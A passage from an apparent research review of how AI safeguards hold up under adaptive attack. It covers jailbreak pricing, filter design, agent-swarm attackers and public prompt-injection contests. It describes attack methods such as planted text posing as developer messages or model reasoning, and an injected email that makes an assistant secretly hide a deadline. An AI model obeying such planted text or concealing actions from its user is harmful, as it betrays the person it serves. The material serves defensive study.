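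Tseng and colleagues tried two further defences. First, they trained an attacker to find a weakness in KataGo and then trained KataGo against it, repeating this for nine rounds. The final version beat all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used for that version, won 81% of games against it when it searched 512 positions per move. They also built a professional-level program on a different type of network, a vision transformer, and the ring trick beat it too. They suspect that the fault lies in self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself. Because its opponent plays the same way it does, the program may never encounter the positions that would expose its mistakes.

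The defences made attacks harder. The original attacker had won 97% of games against a KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move, and no later attacker did as well against a program that searched deeply. But the defended programs still lost in ways that an amateur could easily avoid. Each round of training improved KataGo's handling of particular rings, but the improvement did not generalise to rings as a whole.

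### How far the results generalise

Most of these studies tested defences one at a time, whereas companies usually protect their models with several layers of safeguards. But layers help most when each one already stops a fair share of attacks. If three layers fail independently and each lets through half of all attacks, 12.5% get past all three. If each lets through 90%, as many of the defences Nasr and colleagues tested did, 73% get past all three.

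Real layers may do worse than this, because an attacker can look for one input that beats them all. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested combinations of image detectors and found them not much harder to beat than the individual detectors. Nasr and colleagues also got past combinations of several text detectors. Both results concern layers that work in similar ways, so they are weaker evidence about combinations of very different layers.

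Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on the attackers' computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computation that would take. They argue that a defence has no real security if a cluster of ordinary processors can overcome it in a day. That is reasonable for a defence presented as stopping all attacks, but the tests don't show whether some of the twelve would deter a casual attacker. The search program also received the detectors' confidence scores, which real attackers may not be able to see. The contestants, however, succeeded with only a text box and a view of what the agent was doing.

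The choice of defences could have biased the results as well. The five studies chose them in different ways:

| Study | Defences tested | Defeated at least partly | How the researchers chose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 10 | 10 | The first seven papers on detection |
| *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* | 9 | 7 | Unproven defences at one conference that claimed full white-box security |
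| Tramèr and colleagues | 13 | 13 | Papers from three leading conferences, one for each main idea |
| Zhan and colleagues | 8 | 8 | Practical examples of the main approaches |
| Nasr and colleagues | 12 | 12 | Well-known examples of four approaches |

The earlier samples are hard to dismiss as cherry-picked, because Athalye, Carlini and Wagner took nearly every eligible defence from one conference, and Tramèr and colleagues reported on every defence they had initially picked, including any that survived. The two language-model studies chose their defences more freely, and their samples overlap. The only defences with mathematical proofs in any of the studies were ones whose proofs cover something other than the attack in question.

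Defences that survive an attack may also get less attention. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty published image defences that later work showed to be ineffective, and notes that academics rarely consider breaking a single defence worth publishing. A failed attempt to break one is presumably even harder to publish. The figure of 50 out of 52 should therefore not be taken as the failure rate for all defences, but it is a good reason not to trust a defence that only its inventors have tested.

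### AI agents as testers

Expert re-tests are slow, and far more defences appear than experts can examine. AI agents have begun to do this work since 2020, when Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" because each one requires an understanding of the particular defence.

*AutoAdvExBench* tests whether an AI agent, given the paper and code for an image defence, can produce altered pictures that defeat it. The benchmark has 51 versions of defences from real research projects and 24 tidier ones written as exercises for students. According to the paper's final version, the strongest combination of agents in 2025 broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real defences. Research code is often messy and badly documented, and most of the code collected for the benchmark would not run after a few hours of work.

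Those agents are now more than a year old, and later ones have done better than human-designed methods on some tasks. *Claudini* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a library of 33 published attack programs and had it write better ones. These were tested on a 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, the defence whose attack success rate rose from 2% to 96% in Nasr and colleagues' re-test. The best new program made the model output a chosen word in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best existing program. Claude had developed it on three unrelated models, without access to the target.

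Most of the improvement came from recombining and tuning known methods, and Claude did much worse without the library. Tramèr and colleagues had also needed only known techniques, so this is less of a limitation than it sounds. The attack requires full access to a model's parameters, so it suits open-weight models best. In *AutoRISE* (2026), an agent that could rewrite its own attack program found strategies that worked on five model families.

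The most demanding automated test so far comes from Google DeepMind. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) assigned eight teams of two agents to each of 100 prompt-injection scenarios. The agents shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. They tried to make the target model take a harmless but unrelated action, such as logging a health reading while it was booking a tutor. The table shows the share of scenarios in which they succeeded.

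| Target model | Gemini 3.8 Flash as attacker, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon as attacker, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon as attacker, up to 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 93% | 95% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon would have appeared completely secure if the attacker had been Gemini 3.8 Flash. An adaptive test can go out of date as soon as a more capable attacker is available, even if the defence stays the same. The table also shows progress by defenders, since Gemini 4 Argon resisted far more attacks than the older Gemini models.

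These rates may overstate the danger to users. Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's separate protections against prompt injection, and a model that agrees to log a health reading might still refuse to send someone's passwords to a stranger. They argue, however, that an attacker can sometimes combine harmless-looking steps to produce a harmful result.

### Testing habits in 2026

More researchers now test defences for language models adaptively, but the quality of the tests varies widely. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) is one of the more thorough examples. Its attacker, a language model that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds, made more than 20,000 attacks on nine defensive set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked its secrets. The only one that did not fail was an ordinary program that checked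 each answer before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a program probably works best when the secret is a known piece of text, and one that recognises dangerous advice would be harder to write.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared static and adaptive attacks on a range of existing defences. On one small model, the average success rate of the best attack rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that had done well on static tests, including MELON and MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues had measured attack success rates of 95% and 96% against those two. The models differed, but the gap suggests that two adaptive tests can give very different results for the same defence.

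Some newer defences work outside the model by restricting what an agent may do. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) warned in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that the evidence for these defences came almost entirely from static benchmarks. They ran an adaptive test on one such defence, Progent, which had cut the success rate of static attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. The adaptive attack did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging, but they used one hand-written attack on one weak model.

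*APEX* (2026), a defence published in October, reports an attack success rate of 0% under adaptive attack on two benchmarks. Its developers also tried an adaptive attack on AgentDojo, but left AgentDojo out of their reported adaptive tests after finding that the attack did little better than the original ones. They acknowledge that a broader evaluation would need attacks better suited to AgentDojo. Stronger attacks exist. Kurakin and colleagues' agents succeeded in 99 of 100 scenarios against a closely related model, DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash, although that model was not protected by *APEX*.

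However, developers of defences cannot always obtain strong attacks. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark for agent defences, reports that its own attacks are weak against the latest models and attributes this to a shortage of attack research. Kurakin and colleagues found that most teams with effective adaptive attackers do not release them, for fear of misuse, so nobody else can run them on newer models. The only public attacker that Kurakin and colleagues could reproduce succeeded in 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's protections switched on. A version of their own method, limited to 25 tries per scenario, succeeded in 6.

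## What it costs to break current models' safeguards

Most re-tests of published defences measured only whether an attacker with few limits on effort could succeed. The companies that run the leading chatbots combine several safeguards, and testers have begun to measure how much time or money it takes to get past them. By these measures, some models have become much harder to misuse since 2024, while others can still be misused with widely known methods that take little time or money.

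### The layers around a model

Developers usually start with refusal training, which rewards the model for declining harmful requests. They add filters, separate programs that read the user's messages and the model's replies and can block either. They may also monitor accounts for patterns across conversations, and warn or ban users who seem to be seeking dangerous help.

Suppose someone asks for instructions for making a poison gas and says they are for a novel. The model may comply, and the input filter may treat the request as a question about fiction. The output filter is more likely to catch the instructions, because they look much the same whatever the excuse. If it blocks them and the user tries twenty more such stories, account monitoring can detect the pattern. Developers do act against individual users. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used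 Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons, and said it had voluntarily blocked the scientists (Gounder, *Anthropic report*, 2026).

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from August 2026, lists three further practices: leaving dangerous material out of the training data, controlling who gets access, and testing models before release.

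Filters and account monitoring work only while the developer runs the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, points out in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch off its filters and cheaply remove its refusals.

### Training a filter from written rules

Anthropic's filters are the best documented. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two classifiers, one for inputs and one for outputs. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The list might permit questions about how vaccines work and forbid instructions for growing a dangerous virus. A language model then writes many examples of both kinds, in many languages and styles, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on these and on a large pool of harmless text. When a new threat appears, the company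 can edit the list and generate new examples.

The output classifier reads an answer as the model writes it, so it can stop the answer partway. The input classifier also catches attempts to evade the output classifier, such as requests to disguise the answer.

Anthropic tested its Constitutional Classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 artificial attack prompts. The share that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%, according to NeuronFeed's *Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block 95% of AI jailbreak attempts*. That is a large improvement, but on a static test. Anthropic also had people attack the system for thousands of hours, including 183 independent researchers who tried to find a universal jailbreak for a prototype. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that participants in a bug-bounty programme found a universal jailbreak. An unofficial copy of the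 company's account of *Constitutional Classifiers* puts the prizes at $55,000.

Anthropic's classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of computation and raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

The successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), makes three changes. Its main classifier evaluates each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because an answer in disguised language may look harmless on its own. A classifier that needs little compute screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. Simple classifiers called probes check the model's internal activity, which the model computes anyway.

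The two-stage design saves money because most traffic is harmless. If the cheap classifier costs 2% as much to run as the expensive one and passes on one exchange in 200, the average cost is 2% + 0.5% = 2.5%, or a fortieth, of the cost of running the expensive classifier on everything. The actual saving was also 40-fold, measured against the new system's own single-stage version rather than the 2025 classifiers. Many false alarms from the cheap classifier are acceptable because they lead only to a second check, but any attack it misses never reaches the expensive one.

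Probes may also avoid the limit that Ball and colleagues proved for filters that use little compute, because that limit does not apply to filters with access to a model's internal activity. If the model has decoded a harmful request, its internal activity may contain some trace of that even when the text looks innocent.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a new system that refused 0.05% of real traffic. People attacked it for more than 1,700 hours, and no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

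A filter that blocks only 0.05% of exchanges blocks about 500 per million. If ten of those million exchanges came from people seeking weapons, and the filter caught all ten, 98% of the blocks would affect harmless users. A company therefore can't treat a single block as proof of bad intent, and needs to look for repeated attempts before it closes an account.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI measured how long its own experts took to find universal jailbreaks for biological misuse requests in two leading systems released six months apart. The first system took 10 minutes, because a publicly known weakness was enough. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. Both jailbreaks worked about equally well.

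AISI says safeguards are harder to break because of added layers, including real-time monitors such as Anthropic's classifiers and safety training that teaches a model to reason about its rules. It expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours to get past these layers.

The 40-fold figure comes from one search on each of only two systems. Another team might have been faster or slower, and AISI does not present the figure as an average. Both searches succeeded, however, and AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Its report covers models released up to October 2025.

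Progress was also uneven across systems and topics. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to break. Within a single model, safeguards were often much easier to bypass for requests outside biology, and a few harmful requests needed no jailbreak. One reason is that developers have built some filters for one topic only. Another is that a topic with few innocent uses is easier to block without annoying ordinary customers. Filtering instructions for spreading a pathogen inconveniences very few people, but filtering hacking techniques would also block computer security staff, who use many of the same techniques as criminals.

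More capable models were not reliably more resistant to attack. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, with their resistance to attacks from a public contest, and found that the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). A capable model can even be easier to misuse if it can read a language or code that its monitor can't.

AISI's red-team posts from July to November 2026 were mainly about how AI agents behave in tests and whether monitors catch them misbehaving. The newest public figures on the cost of misuse come from other organisations.

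### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI has measured the cost in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built 1,500 candidate jailbreaks from 67 components of known ones, such as role-play, encodings and appeals to false authority. A program assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the combinations for the other 500. The team tested the candidates on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains, most of which it had drafted with a jailbroken copy of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

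A candidate counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one or more domains. To save money, the team first tried each candidate on eight requests per domain and dropped any that failed on more than half. They repeated this with 24 requests before the full test.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert candidates | Cost of finding one by random search |
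|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above about $14,000 |

The prices for Grok and Gemini are averages: the amount spent on testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. But a real attacker needs only one, and ten minor variants of one trick are a single weakness. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what an attacker would spend before finding the first:

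$$\text{cost}=c\,\big[k+s(K-k)\big]\times\frac{V}{W}\times r$$

Here c is the average price of sending one request to the model. The attacker tries each candidate on k = 8 requests and tests those that pass, a share s of the total, on K = 103. It takes about 103 requests to tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75%. The expression in square brackets is therefore the average number of requests per candidate. V is the number of candidates and W is the number expected to pass both tests, so the attacker tries an average of V/W candidates for each one that passes both. The factor r is at least 1 and raises the price when the successful candidates resemble one another.

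Suppose a request costs two cents, a tenth of candidates survive the first test, one in 100 passes both, and none are near-copies. The attacker sends an average of 17.5 requests per candidate, which costs 35 cents, and spends about $35 to find one that passes both tests.

By this formula, a universal jailbreak cost $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In biology, random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models.

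With no successes, W is zero and the formula gives no finite price, so the team used a standard statistical rule to estimate a minimum. If 0.3% of possible candidates worked, a random sample of 1,000 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time. After 1,000 failures, the team could therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of such candidates work, which means an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average. That puts the minimum price at $14,200. The true price could be much higher, or there may be no universal jailbreak of this kind to find.

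The widely quoted contrast between $58 and $14,000 therefore compares an average with a minimum from a different calculation. Using the same formula for both still leaves a very large gap, with the minimum at 69 to 139 times the price for Grok 4.5 and 24 to 46 times the price for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The exact dollar amounts are less reliable than the ranking of the models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary for a general audience, gives $24 as the cost of breaking Grok 4.5's safeguards in cyber, making it the model's cheapest domain. The formula gives $206, making cyber the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok failed. The summary also says the $58 attack works in every domain, although random search found no universal jailbreak for biology. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the typical price ranged from $285 to $3,300 depending on how the attacker screened candidates,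 but the order of the models stayed the same throughout.

The minimum applies only to attackers who search this way. Timm and colleagues ran what was in effect a large static test. They left out methods that repeatedly adjust an attack in response to the model's answers, because these were too expensive to run at this scale, but noted that such methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. Skill also made a large difference. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's candidates were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones.

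Other omissions make the prices lower than what a real attacker would pay. The prices cover only model usage fees, not the work of building the toolkit or the cost of replacing accounts that the developer closes.

Some of the safeguards' apparent strength in biology may come from the grading. A language model graded the answers, and a check against human judgement showed that it missed 33% of the successful jailbreaks in biology. If it missed a third of successes at random, a jailbreak that always worked would score 67% and fall short of the 75% threshold. Its errors can't be that uniform, because ten of the expert's candidates did pass in biology against the older Grok 4.3. The zeros for Claude and GPT look more reliable, because people checked 200 randomly chosen answers from the slightly older Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no successful jailbreaks.

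Newer models were not always better protected. Grok 4.5 no longer had the ten biology weaknesses of Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many universal jailbreaks in each of the other four domains.

### Chances per attempt in late 2026

Gray Swan measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. Its tests cover 54 models and include single messages and longer conversations. The table shows three models tested in November 2026. The last column gives how many attempts would be needed for a 50% chance of at least one success in biology, if attempts were independent.

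| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Tries for an even chance (biology) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 24 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 21 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 11 |

These rates are low for attacks designed to succeed, but not low enough to stop someone who can keep trying. Gray Swan collects attacks through public competitions, so its tests of a new model may use jailbreaks developed on older ones. Attacks tuned to the new model could succeed more often.

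Success in Gray Swan's November 2026 contest depended heavily on the attacker. Over twelve days, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, succeeded even once. The average participant made more than 1,200 attempts, and if each attempt had an independent 2.8% chance of success, almost everyone who made that many would have succeeded at least once. Some people surely gave up early, but a minority with skill or persistence must account for most of the 157,308 successes.

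### How much harm a jailbreak allows

A success rate counts all successes equally. But a jailbreak that works on 1% of requests and produces a complete, workable plan is more dangerous than one that works on 10% and produces only what a school chemistry textbook contains. A jailbreak's severity depends on how many requests it works for, how complete and accurate the answers are, how much skill it takes to use, and what the user could have found elsewhere.

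Testers define a successful jailbreak differently. AISI's universal jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Anthropic's headline result for its newer classifiers counts only attacks that answer all eight target questions in full. It would exclude a jailbreak that answered six, which might be enough for someone with one question. Timm and colleagues required specific and relevant answers but did not check whether they were correct. Earlier research found that jailbreaks can make a model less capable, an effect known as the jailbreak tax. Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which the effect disappears as models improve, so developers can't rely on it.

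An audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, shows why resistance to universal jailbreaks is not enough. In spring 2026, GAO staff obtained feasible attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in under 12 hours each. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, two of the plans involved a car bomb and two an attack on the electricity grid. The safeguards refused requests, deleted information or suspended accounts, but the auditors got round them with common techniques. They checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The information was not new, but the chatbots turned it into viable plans within hours, which might otherwise have taken weeks or months.

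FAR.AI's tests a few months later found no universal jailbreak for Claude or GPT, meaning a fixed technique that worked on three-quarters of all requests in a domain. This is compatible with the auditors' results, because a model can resist such techniques and still give a patient user one dangerous answer. The auditors needed only one plan from each chatbot and could change their approach as they went. They also used earlier versions of the models.

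These differences make results from separate tests hard to compare. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models.

### The cost to legitimate users

The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, which the benchmarking firm launched in December 2026, combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones of the same type, giving more weight to the refusals. It includes both because a model that refused everything would be impossible to jailbreak but useless. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. The index draws on four public tests and a new one that checks whether refusals hold up under common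 jailbreaking techniques. It is a useful guide for companies choosing a model, but a good score could hide poor resistance to attack, since only one of the five tests was designed mainly to measure that.

False refusals mostly affect particular professions. Anthropic's figure of 0.05% is an average over all traffic, most of which presumably has nothing to do with weapons. False refusals are far more common in biology. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tested 16 combinations of models and software on 61 routine research tasks and 46 fictional ones that concealed a hazard. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones, so even the strictest let through 38% of the hazardous tasks. Some models refused many routine tasks and still failed to refuse many hazardous ones, so stricter refusals alone would not solve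 the problem.

Refusals can also change after a model's release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks models from ten developers using 542 biology prompts. Most models were stable over a month, but in early November 2026 one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of harmless prompts to about 57%. Such a change may help researchers, and it may or may not weaken the safeguard. A jailbreak price from July would not reflect it.

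### Whether a higher price is a solution

The best safeguards have become harder to break. Breaking them takes seven hours of expert work, or $14,000 and a good toolkit, which is enough to stop most people acting on impulse. Specialists' views have shifted too. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, has worked on robustness for a decade and was fairly pessimistic about defences against misuse until recently, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

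An organised group could afford either amount, and an attacker pays to find a universal jailbreak only once. Spread over 1,000 harmful requests, $14,200 comes to about $14 each. If the developer fixes the weakness after ten requests, it comes to $1,420 each, and the attacker has to start again. The speed of detection can therefore matter as much as the initial cost.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers who find one have no safe and reliable way to report it. Ordinary software companies solved much of this problem decades ago with formal disclosure rules.

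The largest obstacle is that attackers can choose which model to attack. Someone with $1,000 who cannot break Claude Fable 5 can turn to Grok 4.5, so raising the price of breaking Claude from $14,000 to $140,000 would make no difference to that person. Attackers need only the model that is cheapest to break among those capable of the task. FAR.AI argues that weak protection is largely a developer's choice, since competitors already use the defences that would raise the price.

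Strong safeguards on one model matter when no other model can be used for the same harm. AISI calls the resulting delay an "adaptation buffer", which is time for defenders to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available. According to outside data that AISI cites, open-weight models were four to eight months behind the leading closed ones in 2025. A perfect safeguard on the most capable model would have given defenders about that much time, or less if a closed competitor with weaker protection caught up sooner.

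## Hijacked agents: public competitions and designs that limit the damage

The safeguards that make jailbreaks harder are much less useful against prompt injection, because the user's request is ordinary and the attack comes from someone else. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, point out that an agent that abandons its task whenever an email looks suspicious stops the attack but doesn't do what the user asked. The agent needs to ignore the planted instructions and still use the rest of the email.

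### Instructions and data in one stream

SQL injection became preventable because programmers can send a database its commands and data separately. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by surname. The website first sends the database a template, roughly "find all orders for the customer named ___", and the database works out how to run it. The website then supplies the surname. If someone types a database command into the surname box, the database searches for that text as a surname and finds no match.

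A language model has no equivalent of the blank. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) traces the problem to applications joining the user's request and the outside text into a single stream of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. (Willison, a programmer, named prompt injection after SQL injection, which it resembles.) Developers mark which parts come from the user and which from a web page, and they train models to give the user's words priority. But the markers are part of the same stream, and the priority is a tendency learned from examples.

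Attackers exploit this by imitating text that the model has learned to trust. In a 2025 competition, one of the most common methods was to disguise planted text as a message from the agent's developer, and versions of it worked on every model. In a later competition, the method with the highest success rate imitated the model's own reasoning.

A strict rule against following instructions in outside text would not work either. An agent that pays an invoice has to follow the payment instructions on it, and an agent that fixes a bug has to follow the bug report. Whether an instruction is legitimate depends on what the user wanted, and the agent has to infer that from the same stream of text that contains the instruction.

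A hijacked agent is dangerous because it can do things the attacker cannot. For example, a stranger with no access to your emails could trick your email assistant into deleting them. Security specialists call a program a "confused deputy" when someone with fewer permissions tricks it into misusing its own, and Willison applies the term to AI assistants.

### The competitions

Gray Swan runs the largest public tests of how often such tricks work. Contestants attack anonymous models in simulated workplaces and win prizes when they succeed.

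*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest from March and April 2025 with $171,800 in prizes. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules, and more than 62,000 of the attempts succeeded. All 22 models failed repeatedly. Contestants could attack as the user or through planted text. Planted text succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks made as the user. For forbidden actions, such as changing permissions on a computer system, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%.

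The organisers then selected 4,700 of the best attacks, covering 44 scenarios, and ran them on 19 models. With one attack per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten attacks per scenario, the figure approached 100% for most models. An attacker starting from nothing would do worse, because all of these attacks had already worked on some model. But attackers can copy successful attacks from one another, so the results are a fair indication of the risk once good attacks circulate.

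A second contest dealt only with planted text. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and gave the user no hint of it. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A planted message gets the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user sees a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

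Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results and against Claude in 13. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so contestants showed no sign of running out of weaknesses to exploit, even in the strongest model.

Dziemian and colleagues also re-ran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never succeeded on Claude. A developer who tests a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones could therefore get a perfect score that is only weak evidence that the model is secure. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*,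 by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, likewise concludes that security tests have to keep changing.

Some attacks needed only a few changed words to work in new settings. One template, which presented the situation as a simulation with its own control panel, succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A single contestant submitted every version.

Gray Swan held the third contest in November 2026. Its results rank 24 models, but the totals published with them cover 26. Those totals are probably for this contest, with two models missing from the ranking. They can't be all-time totals, because Gray Swan has tested 147 models since 2024. The totals don't separate prompt injections from jailbreaks.

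| | Spring 2025 | Dziemian and colleagues | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | nearly 2,000 | 464 | 4,508 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 | 5.7 million |
| Models | 22 | 13 | 26 (24 ranked) |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 | 157,308 |
| Successes per attempt | about 3.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% |

### Why the rates are not comparable

The contests used different models and scenarios and counted different things, so the last row of the table isn't enough to conclude that agents barely improved in a year and a half.

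The competitions also define "attempt" differently. In the November contest, every message from a contestant counts as an attempt, while Dziemian and colleagues count every try of an attack, including those never submitted for judging. Their contestants submitted only a quarter of their tries, and 12.8% of the submissions succeeded, four times the rate per attempt. The 2025 contest likewise had a success rate of about 3.4% per attempt but 12.7% per session.

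The definition of success matters as much. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its final reply met the other conditions, such as hiding the attack, in only about half of those cases, so its rate was 8.5%. If harmful actions alone are counted, Claude Opus 4.5's rate is about 2% instead of 0.5%. The higher figures are more relevant to someone worried about stolen money, since a thief may not care whether the victim finds out afterwards.

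A model's failure rate can differ several-fold depending on which attacks are used. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 0.5% of all attempts in the competition and 2.5% of the re-run attacks. On a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, it failed 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten tries and 63% with 100. If each try had an independent 4.7% chance of success, those rates would have been 38% and 99%. The measured rate was close to this prediction after ten tries but far below it after 100, which suggests that some scenarios were much harder to break than others.

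Contestants also had advantages that real attackers lack. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, they could read the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. A real attacker would have to guess what the agent was doing and which tools it had. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The contestants' extra knowledge supports that claim, but more skilled people or automated attackers that make more attempts could still exceed the rates.

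Developers' figures are hard to compare because each company uses different tests. VentureBeat found that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8 used the attack set from the 2025 contest, an automated attacker and 129 simulated browser environments, while OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 used an internal test of the model's connections to other services.

### Signs of progress

Comparisons on a single test are more informative. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) updates the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science with advisers from 30 countries. The update found that prompt-injection success rates had fallen slightly over time among major models released from April 2024 onwards, but skilled attackers who had ten tries still succeeded about half the time.

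The figures come from AI developers and trace back to the team behind the 2025 contest, so they don't independently confirm that contest's results. They do suggest that newer models resist the same kind of attack better, and Claude Opus 4.5's 33.6% attack success rate after ten tries continues the trend.

Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, describes a similar change in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). In the company's first contest, in September 2024, some Chinese open-weight models failed within minutes, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic usually failed within about a day. Fredrikson says models have since become substantially more robust. The best contestant on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, but attacking agents requires more technical knowledge than attacking chatbots did, so fewer people are able and willing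 to try. A falling success rate in a public contest could therefore partly reflect a shortage of good attackers. In October 2026, Gray Swan started a contest for prompt injection alone, with $300,000 in prizes.

In an informal test reported in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) invited the public to email an assistant and try to make it reveal a secret file. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a few lines of security instructions. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and the secret never leaked.

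Zero successes in 6,000 independent tries would give 95% confidence that the success rate for such emails was below about 0.05%. But this bound is a poor guide to a determined attacker's chances. Irarrázaval had told the assistant not to answer emails, to save money, so most attackers received no feedback and could not refine their attempts. The assistant had also noted in its memory that the emails looked like a security exercise. At first it processed emails in batches, where a few obvious attacks made it more suspicious of the emails that followed. The result is still encouraging for ordinary users, because a stranger who emails their assistant without getting feedback is in much the same position as most of these attackers.

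### When more attacks make a weaker agent

Researchers test many defences for agents on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that simulates email, Slack messages, a cloud drive, banking and travel planning. Each test pairs a task from the user with one from an attacker, whose instructions appear in the data that the agent reads. *PromptArmor* (2025) explains that AgentDojo determines whether each task was completed by comparing the final state of the simulated environment with the expected one. For example, if the attacker wanted money sent to a certain account, the benchmark can check whether it arrived.

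A defence therefore gets two scores, the attack success rate and the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes.

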